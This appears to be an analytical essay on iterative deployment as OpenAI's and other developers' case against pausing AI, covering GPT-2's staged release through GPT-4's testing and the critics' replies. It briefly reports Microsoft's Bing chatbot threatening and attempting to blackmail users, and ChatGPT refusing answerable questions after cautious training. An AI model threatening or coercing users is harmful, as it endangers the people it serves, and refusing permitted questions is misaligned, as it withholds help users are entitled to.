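# Iterative deployment as the frontier developers' argument against pausing AI

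## What iterative deployment means and how it becomes a case against pausing

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing increasingly capable AI models and using the lessons of each release to make the next model safer. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The practice also underlies an argument against pausing AI development. If gradual release teaches researchers how to make AI safe and gives everyone else time to adjust, then a pause would deprive the world of experience it needs and leave it less prepared for powerful systems.

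OpenAI's chief executive summarized the strategy in April 2026, writing in *Our principles* that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that working out how to live with each level takes time (Altman, 2026). Altman wrote that OpenAI also needs progress on alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. He expected periods in which the company would have to solve serious problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further with our work". The strategy as stated here does not rule out a pause. Using it to argue against one requires further claims, which depend on exactly what developers release and what a pause would stop.

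### Training, deployment and frontier developers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages in building a general-purpose AI model. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside its network, until the model has absorbed a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer alternates between refining the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, and testing it, until it meets its specifications.

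Deployment means putting a trained model to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the word both to a developer's own use and to use by customers or the public. California's frontier AI bill defines it more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, according to the summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The enacted wording, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, excludes access that a company gives mainly so that others can develop or evaluate the model, so sharing a model with outside testers does not count as deploying it. Iterative deployment relies on this narrower sense, because the public cannot adapt to a model that only its makers can use.

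Once a model is in use, its developer typically collects feedback, tracks the model's performance and fixes faults that testing did not reveal. Iterative deployment extends this process from one model to the next. When people misuse one model in a new way, the developer creates a new test or training method and applies it to the next model.

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's bill defines them as developers that use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Because a fixed threshold becomes outdated as computing power grows, the bill requires the state's technology department to reconsider the definition every year from 2027.

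### Staged release, restricted access and internal deployment

Staged release means releasing a single model in steps, by size or by group of users, while watching for harm. OpenAI adopted the term in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first. Most frontier models now run on their developers' own servers. For these models, according to *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the term has no precise definition but roughly means that a company limits access at first and fixes what goes wrong before widening it. Iterative deployment concerns a series of models, and a company can do either without the other. For example, a company that launches five successive models, each to everybody on the first day, is deploying iteratively without staging any of the releases.

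Under restricted access, a developer offers a model only to vetted users or organisations. The restriction may be the first step of a staged release or may last for the life of the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI split its GPT-5.6 model into restricted tiers in 2026, after US officials found its capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models. Most people outside the vetted group gain no experience with a restricted model.

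The form of access also determines whether a developer can correct a mistake. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places access on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through the cloud or a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. At the first four levels, the developer can still change the model or switch it off. Once outsiders have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and the model's safeguards are easier to remove. A strategy of learning from errors and fixing them therefore fits the closed end of the scale much better than the open end.

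Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, including one it has not released. It may precede release or be permanent. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did. Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. The definition that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) made standard covers only systems that the developer keeps to itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model.

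For the argument about pausing, internal and external use differ in who learns from them. Problems in a public product become visible, and companies often respond with improvements. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces no such signals for governments or the public. The developer can still learn a good deal from it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, which revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had seen. Internal use can therefore give researchers, but not the rest of society, some of the benefits of deployment without a release.

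### Kinds of pause

A pause halts either the training or the release of models beyond a stated capability. If a company stops releasing models but goes on training them, its most capable systems keep improving out of public view. If it stops training, it does not build the next model, but people can still use and study the models already on the market.

Even a halt to training may cover only part of the process. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By the start of that year, capability gains were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A halt to pre-training alone would therefore slow progress but not necessarily stop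 it.

Pauses also differ in who takes part. In 2026, OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks (Kahn, 2026), and Anthropic halted some of its own for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). Neither halt bound other developers. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads the field. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the company's view, a credible slowdown would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Governments can also impose a halt, as when Anthropic had to suspend two released models for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

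Pauses also differ in how they end. A fixed-term pause expires on its date whether or not anybody has used the time well. A pause can instead last until developers meet a condition, such as passing a security audit, but then somebody has to judge whether they have met it, and the pause could end within days or continue indefinitely. Anthropic's pre-training delay had a minimum term and could be extended.

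All of these differ from pacing, the 2026 proposal to slow capability progress so that safety work keeps up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

### The argument in five premises

Pieced together from the developers' statements, the case against pausing has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Continuity: capability grows in steps small enough for lessons from one model to apply to the next.
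2. Learning: real use reveals safety problems, and ways to fix them, that testing before release would miss.
3. Adaptation: people and institutions prepare better when they meet AI in gradual steps.
4. Stopping: mistakes stay small enough to correct, and developers will hold back once they no longer are.
5. Pause: a pause would forgo this learning and adaptation without gaining as much in return.

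Conclusion: a pause would leave the world less prepared for highly capable AI than continued release would.

The continuity premise is a claim about how the technology develops. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two ways artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that is generally smarter than humans), might arrive. If it comes as a sudden leap, today's models are useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. If it is one point in a series of ever more useful systems, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The premise requires only that enough lessons carry over at each step for the developer to begin the next one better informed. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems".

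The learning premise concerns researchers, chiefly those working for the developers. They can test a model only for failures they have thought of, but millions of users will try things no tester would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this some support, finding that pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

Society adapts to AI as legislators write rules, schools change how they examine students, security teams repair software, and ordinary people find out what a chatbot gets wrong. OpenAI had already argued in February 2023 that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. Society's adaptation and a developer's learning can happen separately. A developer might learn a great deal from a restricted release that the public never notices, or learn little about alignment from a popular product that changes how millions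 of people work.

Continuity matters to both groups. If one model is vastly more capable than the last, the researchers' methods may fail on it, and institutions that adjusted to the older model will still face a shock. The stopping premise also matters to both, because trial and error is reasonable only while the errors are survivable. This premise combines forecasts of how large accidents will be and how companies will behave. In support of the second forecast, OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might keep the model in a constrained environment, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

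If all four of these premises are true, a developer has good reason to release its models gradually rather than build the same models in secret. Capability advances equally fast either way, and the only difference is how many people see it. A pause on training would slow that advance. Someone could accept the first four premises and still favour a pause, on the grounds that researchers have not finished studying the models they already have, or that legislatures need several years to respond to what is already on the market.

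So the comparison depends on the fifth premise, which is more plausible for some kinds of pause than for others. A halt to releases while training continues is the easiest to argue against, because society loses experience and dangerous capabilities arrive no later. A halt by one company has a similar weakness if its rivals reach the same capabilities at about the same time. A halt to training by every frontier developer is much harder to argue against, because society loses only the experience people would have had with models that do not yet exist, and dangerous capabilities may arrive substantially later.

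### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with made-up numbers shows what the fifth premise has to establish. Suppose that preparation, meaning everything researchers and institutions do to get ready, accumulates at a steady monthly rate until a dangerous capability arrives. The total on arrival is the rate multiplied by the number of months.

| Illustrative scenario | Preparation per month | Months until dangerous capability | Preparation on arrival |
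|---|---|---|---|
| Continued releases | 3 units | 24 | 72 units |
| Pause | 2 units | 40 | 80 units |
| Pause with an earlier arrival | 2 units | 30 | 60 units |

In the first two rows, the world prepares 50% faster with releases than with a pause, as the learning and adaptation premises would suggest. The pause still produces more preparation in total, 80 units against 72, because preparation continues for 16 months longer.

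In the third row, only the arrival time changes. The capability arrives after 30 months instead of 40, perhaps because computing power and methods accumulated unused during the pause and allowed a sudden jump afterwards (an overhang). Preparation reaches only 60 units, so continued release is the better policy. The two policies break even at 36 months, when preparation at 2 units a month also reaches 72. If the capability arrives at 40 months, continued release is still better if preparation during the pause falls below 1.8 units a month.

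Steady rates are a simplification. Experience with a model close to the dangerous one may be worth more than the same amount of experience with a weaker one, which would favour continued release. Preparation may also have a threshold. If handling the capability safely takes 75 units, 80 is enough but 72 is not, and if it takes 200, neither policy is enough. With either change, the comparison still depends on both how fast the world prepares and when the dangerous capability arrives. The case against pausing therefore needs an estimate of how long a pause would delay that capability, as well as evidence that the world learns faster from releases than it would during a pause.

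## 2019 to 2022: from holding back GPT-2 to releasing ChatGPT

OpenAI began releasing models gradually in 2019, four years before the main debate about a pause, because it was unsure how people would misuse a text generator. Its early releases are the first evidence of what a developer learns this way and how much of that learning requires public access to the model.

### The staged release of GPT-2

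OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given the opening of an article or story, it could continue coherently for a page or more, but not reliably. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a good sample usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

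OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts in bulk. It therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Other laboratories could reproduce GPT-2, so withholding it could only delay others from having such a model. OpenAI hoped AI researchers would use the delay to discuss the implications. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later moved to Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement.

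In February OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing larger versions. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second of four sizes. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this step as a revision of the original stance. OpenAI released the full model in November.

| Parameters | Released in 2019 | What OpenAI published with it |
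|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| 355 million | May | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| 774 million | August | First version of a report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 1.5 billion | November | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and an updated report |

A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that the first reactions from academic language researchers were largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Others defended the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an appeal to publish the model, disputed the assumption that access to AI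 is always good.

By August, critics also had a practical objection. Vanya Cohen, who had built and published a copy of GPT-2 with a colleague at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that a staged release would achieve little because the work was so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

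### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI gave four universities access to the larger models before publishing them. Cornell studied whether people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect GPT-2's text after the model was trained further on a particular subject.

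Cornell's results had the most visible influence on the final decision. Its researchers asked people to rate the credibility of generated articles out of ten. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The second gain was much smaller than the first, which OpenAI said made it more inclined to publish the full model. Middlebury's researchers, however, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and produced models that generated propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

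Reliably detecting text generated by the model remained an unsolved problem. In May, OpenAI built a simple detector that classified 88% of samples correctly for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. Random guessing would have scored 50%. By November, OpenAI had a better detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use.

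The company also watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they had found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no sign that anyone was building a tool to do it. They acknowledged that this method could miss skilled groups such as state agencies, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could run it privately, so OpenAI saw only what people chose to post. The forums were therefore better evidence about amateurs than about the disinformation campaigns that had originally worried the company.

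By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had published larger language models. OpenAI completed its release schedule anyway. Besides considering misuse, it wanted to give later developers an example of a full staged release.

Much of this learning did not depend on public use. Researchers at Cornell and Middlebury obtained their results on the largest model while OpenAI was still withholding it. The public releases added examples of useful applications, such as code completion and grammar correction, and limited evidence from forums. In effect, OpenAI had halted the release of its best model for nine months and kept learning about it throughout, while smaller versions were in circulation. This is a mild counterexample to the pause premise that stopping forfeits the learning. It offers little evidence about a halt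 to training, because other companies kept building larger models during those nine months.

The early form of the adaptation premise also dates from this release. Solaiman and colleagues hoped the delay had given the public time to become "a little more" wary of what they read, and researchers time to prepare defences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, also described the staging as an attempt to buy time. It proposed using such time more formally, with independent audits during a staged release and a neutral board to decide who receives early access. The board would protect auditors from losing access if they published unflattering results.

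### GPT-3 and control through an interface

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API). Customers' software sent text to the model and received a continuation, while OpenAI kept the weights.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its models through an API instead of publishing them. First, the API would bring in revenue to pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, few organisations could have run such large models themselves. Third, the company could respond to misuse. Because it was hard to predict what people would do with the models, OpenAI thought it safer to start with a small group and widen access over time than to publish models it could not take back.

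Customers had to pass a review before launching an application. OpenAI asked who would use it, how risky it was, and how freely it let people generate text, since an application that turned any prompt into unlimited text was especially open to abuse. The company could require human review of the output, a cap on its length or a content filter. It could also cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or covert political campaigns.

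None of this was possible with GPT-2 once its weights were public. OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to find state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had cut them off. If it had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without contacting OpenAI.

Seven months before the API's release, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that somebody would eventually build an easy public interface for generating text at scale, which would let unskilled people misuse language models. OpenAI also addressed this danger with the API, by building such an interface itself and controlling who could use it.

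Those controls made outside research harder. Publishing a model's weights lets people examine its internal workings, a benefit OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 comment. Under the API, the company decided which academics received subsidised or early access, and its programme for them drew tens of thousands of applicants but began with very few places. From 2020 onwards, OpenAI could observe far more about how people used its models, while outsiders depended more on what it chose to tell them. The company was also now earning money from the same releases it used to learn about safety, which made it harder for outsiders to judge which motive had decided a given launch.

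### The lessons of March 2022

In 2022, after almost two years of offering the API, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, the most detailed early case for the learning premise. Its first-listed author was the policy researcher Miles Brundage. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring around the risks its research had predicted, chiefly misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its model for writing code. It later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for purposes it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare, such as promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

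OpenAI revised its policies and monitoring in response. It also found that academic tests of language models often missed the problems it saw in practice. Some reduced very different harms to a single "toxicity" score, and some used multiple-choice questions, although the danger lay in what the models wrote freely. Drawing on this experience, the company built its own measures of harmful output, and classifiers to recognise material such as hate speech and content about self-harm. It then used the classifiers to remove such material from the training data of later models.

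The clearest correction concerned OpenAI's limit on how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. OpenAI had set the limit because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. A trial with longer outputs showed that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger. Internal testing probably would not have revealed this, because it depended on what people wanted to do with the model.

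Even so, the trial involved only a small number of customers, so it supports letting some outsiders use a model under observation much more than it supports releasing one to everybody. The available statistics were also too limited for a stronger conclusion. OpenAI published no breakdown of the misuse it had found, saying only that it hoped to share figures later, and it could count only the misuse it detected. A skilled disinformation team would have been harder to catch than a seller of fake remedies, so disinformation may be rare in OpenAI's records partly because its monitoring missed some.

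OpenAI admitted that it had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have. It also admitted that it had been slow to act against misuse where it had no clear policy. It expected more powerful systems to take longer to evaluate and align, at the expense of immediate profit. OpenAI published this expectation, which fits poorly with a steady schedule of launches, a year before it had to answer calls for a pause.

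### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, which was often not what the user wanted. To address this, OpenAI trained a version called InstructGPT to follow instructions, using people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but on conversations.

The process has three stages. People first write example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learns to imitate them. Trainers then rank several of the model's answers to the same message, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the original model to give answers the reward model scores highly. According to VentureBeat, one of OpenAI's earlier models had learned only by imitation,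 from human examples and from the best of its own outputs. Its successor in the GPT-3.5 series also went through reinforcement learning.

An example from ChatGPT's launch shows the effect on behaviour. Given the false premise that Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. The method also made ChatGPT wordy, because trainers tended to prefer long answers, and training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

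OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In a section of the launch post headed "Iterative deployment", OpenAI (2022) called the chatbot the latest step in that process. It wrote that experience with GPT-3 and Codex had informed the safeguards, including the use of human feedback to greatly reduce harmful and untruthful answers. It asked users to report bad outputs, offered prizes for the best feedback, and said it would apply the lessons to more capable systems. The reasons OpenAI gave in the post all concerned what it would learn. It did not argue there that society needed time to adapt, and it did not mention a pause.

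Deployment was only partly responsible for those safeguards, because alignment research had supplied the method. OpenAI had said in March that it developed InstructGPT to make progress on long-term alignment problems and had no commercial purpose in mind at the start. When it then sold access, developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, which showed that the method was useful outside the laboratory.

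OpenAI had not prepared for the number of people who would use ChatGPT. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Some who did bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. The underlying model had finished training early that year, so capability may well have increased gradually, but the number of people exposed to it rose abruptly. Schools and employers had no more warning than OpenAI's staff.

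### The dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI gave a new explanation for holding back GPT-2. It said it had shown "outsized caution" because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and so treated GPT-2 as practice. It said iterative deployment came from its later view that progress is continuous.

Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that the release had been "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Many security experts had thanked the company for its caution at the time. He said that none of the decision had rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

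The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In the February announcement, OpenAI justified its decision by citing concern about misuse of GPT-2 itself and the need for publication norms. It did not cite a sudden leap. In a 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI gave much the same account as Brundage, saying that it had been unsure about misuse, had released the model in stages, and had published the rest once it saw no significant harm. Brundage's account simplifies events in one respect, because OpenAI did not announce the stages until May.

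OpenAI's claim that it was practising for AGI is also partly true. In August 2019 Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need many past examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. But a developer can want practice without expecting a sudden leap, because practice is at least as useful if progress is gradual and there are more occasions to apply it.

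Brundage was more worried about future releases than about the historical record. He thought the new account treated concerns as alarmist unless someone produced "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued that nobody in February 2019 knew what would happen if OpenAI published the full model, and that the worry looks silly only because people now know that nothing much did. Iterative deployment is meant to test such worries while the developer can still reverse course. With GPT-2, OpenAI could do that only for the model sizes it had not yet published.

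In April 2026, Altman called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He agreed with Brundage about where the strategy came from and with the 2025 document that the caution had been excessive. Whether it was excessive depends on what the company could have known. Holding the model back could be sensible even if the harm never came, because OpenAI could publish the full model at any time but could never recall it, and waiting meant nine months' delay and some lost research on detection.

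Clark drew a different lesson from the same events. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. In an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark maintained that well-founded forecasts of AI risks tend to come true. But he thought he and others had "a poor record" of judging when the harms would arrive and how severe they would be, and he warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

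## Early 2023: OpenAI publishes its case and critics say releases speed up the race

In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT and a month before launching GPT-4, OpenAI published Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company's first full argument for reaching AGI through gradual release. Critics replied that gradual release would not prevent a sudden jump in capability. They also argued that each release pushed competitors to move faster, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems. That winter's launches provide some evidence about the second objection.

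### What the February 2023 document argued

Altman thought the developers of a very powerful system might have only one chance to make it safe. To make such "one shot to get it right" situations rarer, he wanted OpenAI to deploy weaker systems first and adapt as it went. He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very difficult to plan without practical experience. He proposed "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" instead.

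Altman's other reason was that a gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and harms of AI for themselves, give governments time to regulate it, and let people work out what they wanted from the technology "while the stakes are relatively low". This added the adaptation premise to the learning premise OpenAI had relied on when it launched ChatGPT.

Altman also called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately, because OpenAI had done its best safety work with its most capable models. If so, halting training would leave safety researchers without better models to study. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should still increase.

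Altman went further in one passage, writing that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and for the "takeoff", the progression from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, to be slow. They thought that if AGI came early, developers could coordinate more easily and a smaller overhang of unused computing power would have built up. A slow takeoff would then give researchers time to solve safety problems by experiment.

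This preference for an early arrival does not follow from the case for gradual release, because a developer could release models in small steps and take years over each one.

### The conditions in which OpenAI would slow down

Altman rejected stopping the development of AGI forever, which he considered neither possible nor desirable. He did not reject slowing it down, and he described several circumstances in which developers might have to:

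- If the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". His examples of such harms included helping malicious users and accelerating an unsafe race.
- Independent auditors should examine new systems before release. At some point they might also need to review a system before its developer began training it.
- The most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train new models.
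- Public standards should establish when a developer ought to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.
- Developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown "at critical junctures". Even if they had solved alignment, society might need the time to adapt.

The last condition is hard to reconcile with the later argument against pausing. According to that argument, a pause would deprive society of the chance to adapt, whereas Altman expected a slowdown to provide that chance. Both views can be right if slowing down is wasteful early on but valuable near AGI. Developers would then need a way to recognise when to slow down, and Altman named no capability or event that would mark that point.

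He did describe arrangements meant to make it easier for OpenAI to stop. OpenAI capped its shareholders' returns, and its controlling nonprofit could override their interests. Its charter also committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. These arrangements supported the premise that OpenAI could stop, since a company that must maximise profit has a strong reason to keep releasing models.

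### Soares's comments on the draft

Altman had shared a draft with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment. Soares (2023) published his remarks beside the final wording in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, and restated more bluntly those he thought Altman had not taken into account.

Soares did not believe that deploying weak systems would do much about the "one shot" problem. He expected a sharp change in capability that would depend little on how companies released earlier models. If he was right, the continuity premise fails. Altman's draft had presented continuous deployment as a way to "avoid" one-shot scenarios, which he changed to "minimize" in the final version. Soares thought edits like this accommodated other people's views without changing Altman's own.

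He also questioned whether researchers needed deployment to learn, since they could instead study a model's internal workings, an approach known as interpretability. If capabilities stopped advancing immediately, he wrote, there would be "many years' worth of alignment work" to catch up on. This directly challenged the argument against a pause, because it meant researchers would have plenty to do if training halted. It was one researcher's estimate, and he did not itemise the work.

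Soares praised Altman's promise to treat the risks of AGI as existential, and agreed that OpenAI should become more cautious as its systems improved. But he found the condition about shifting harms too vague to understand and doubted that OpenAI would live up to the document.

### Alexander's objection that releases use up time

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to become responsible once climate change is a real threat. He set out the objection that even harmless chatbots can make the world less safe because they "burn timeline". On this view, a company that spends heavily on better chatbots advances the whole field, which leaves alignment researchers less time to learn how to control AI before someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

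Alexander illustrated this with forecasts from the website Metaculus. A year earlier, its users had expected superintelligence in about 2043. They now expected it in 2031, which would cut the time for alignment research from twenty years to eight. He suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

How much faster safety researchers would need to work depends on how far releases brought superintelligence forward. If it went from twenty years away to eight, they would have to work 2.5 times as fast to be equally well prepared. If it went from twenty to seventeen, they would have to work only 18% faster. The Metaculus figures don't show which case is closer to the truth. A forecaster who tries ChatGPT may choose an earlier date because the technology is further along than expected, even if the launch did nothing to speed it up.

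Alexander also argued that OpenAI was not following its own reasoning. A company that wanted society to adjust in steps would release one model, then wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them. His criticism relies on the same premises about learning and adaptation, but applies them in favor of a slower schedule.

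He then reconstructed three stronger arguments that OpenAI might have had in mind, while stressing that he was guessing.

The race argument assumes that safety research is more valuable on advanced models than on early ones. Suppose the responsible developers are two years ahead of the rest. If they slow down now, they will use up that lead teaching chatbots not to say offensive things, whereas if they wait until just before dangerous systems appear, they can use it to study models that might invent weapons. On this argument, they should continue at full speed for now and save their lead for later.

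The compute argument is that fast research today uses up the easy improvements in method, so later progress requires ever larger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If researchers leave those improvements undiscovered, an AI slightly smarter than people could find them itself and quickly become vastly smarter before anyone noticed.

The fire alarm argument is that governments and companies will act only after an AI does something frightening. If faster progress puts that event five years before the greatest danger instead of five months, they have longer to respond.

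All three arguments call for giving up time now in the hope of more useful time later. Alexander doubted that this would work. OpenAI had not kept its lead, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and small startups soon matched its image generator. The alignment researchers he had spoken to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also required companies that had raced for years to become cautious just as their products became most valuable.

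### Google's response to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's rapid spread put pressure on companies that had kept similar technology to themselves. Fortune described people using it in the first 24 hours to debug software, write recipes, ask medical questions and do homework.

Large companies had held back partly to protect their reputations. In 2016, users provoked Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into repeating racist statements. According to Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023), failures like this made the biggest companies reluctant to release their most advanced systems, while a startup such as OpenAI had less to lose.

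After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's management declared a "code red" and loosened its controls. A New York Times report, excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum, described an internal presentation about the changes. Google had created a "Green Lane" to push the employees who check its technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products faster. It also planned to let development teams conduct their own reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* relayed a Bloomberg report that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users.

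This is the best evidence from that winter that one company's release lowered another's safety standards. Weeks later, Altman listed this kind of unsafe race among the harms that could make OpenAI change its plans.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that others in the field agreed with OpenAI that a public release, often labelled a "beta", was the only way to assess harms in the real world. A company that believes this has less reason to finish its reviews before launching, so the belief could justify Google's haste as easily as OpenAI's.

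### Bing's failures in public

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot soon threatened some users and tried to blackmail others. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, because the strange behaviour tended to occur in long ones. In March, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4.

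OpenAI was therefore still preparing its own release of GPT-4 when the public began using a version of the model through Microsoft. Alexander suggested that Microsoft had received a rough draft and skipped some of the training OpenAI would have given it, but he called this "total guesswork". Whatever the cause, OpenAI's months of preparation did not protect the people using Microsoft's version.

The Bing episode gives the learning premise some support. Ordinary users exposed a serious fault, nobody was hurt, and Microsoft could limit the problem within days because it controlled the servers. But testers could have held long conversations with the chatbot before launch, so finding the fault probably didn't require a public release. The episode gives even less support to the fire alarm argument because, as Alexander observed, people laughed the threats off.

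### The months of testing before GPT-4

OpenAI prepared GPT-4 much more thoroughly than it had ChatGPT. The company wrote in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a public account of the model's risks, that it had worked on the model and its deployment plan since early August 2022. It launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

During those seven months, outside experts tried to get dangerous or offensive material from the model, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI used their findings to retrain it. The released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. On sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm, it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often.

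Data from earlier releases contributed to these safety gains, in line with the learning premise. OpenAI took many of the requests it used to train refusals from its customers' traffic, with their consent. It also collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them to train GPT-4's reward model.

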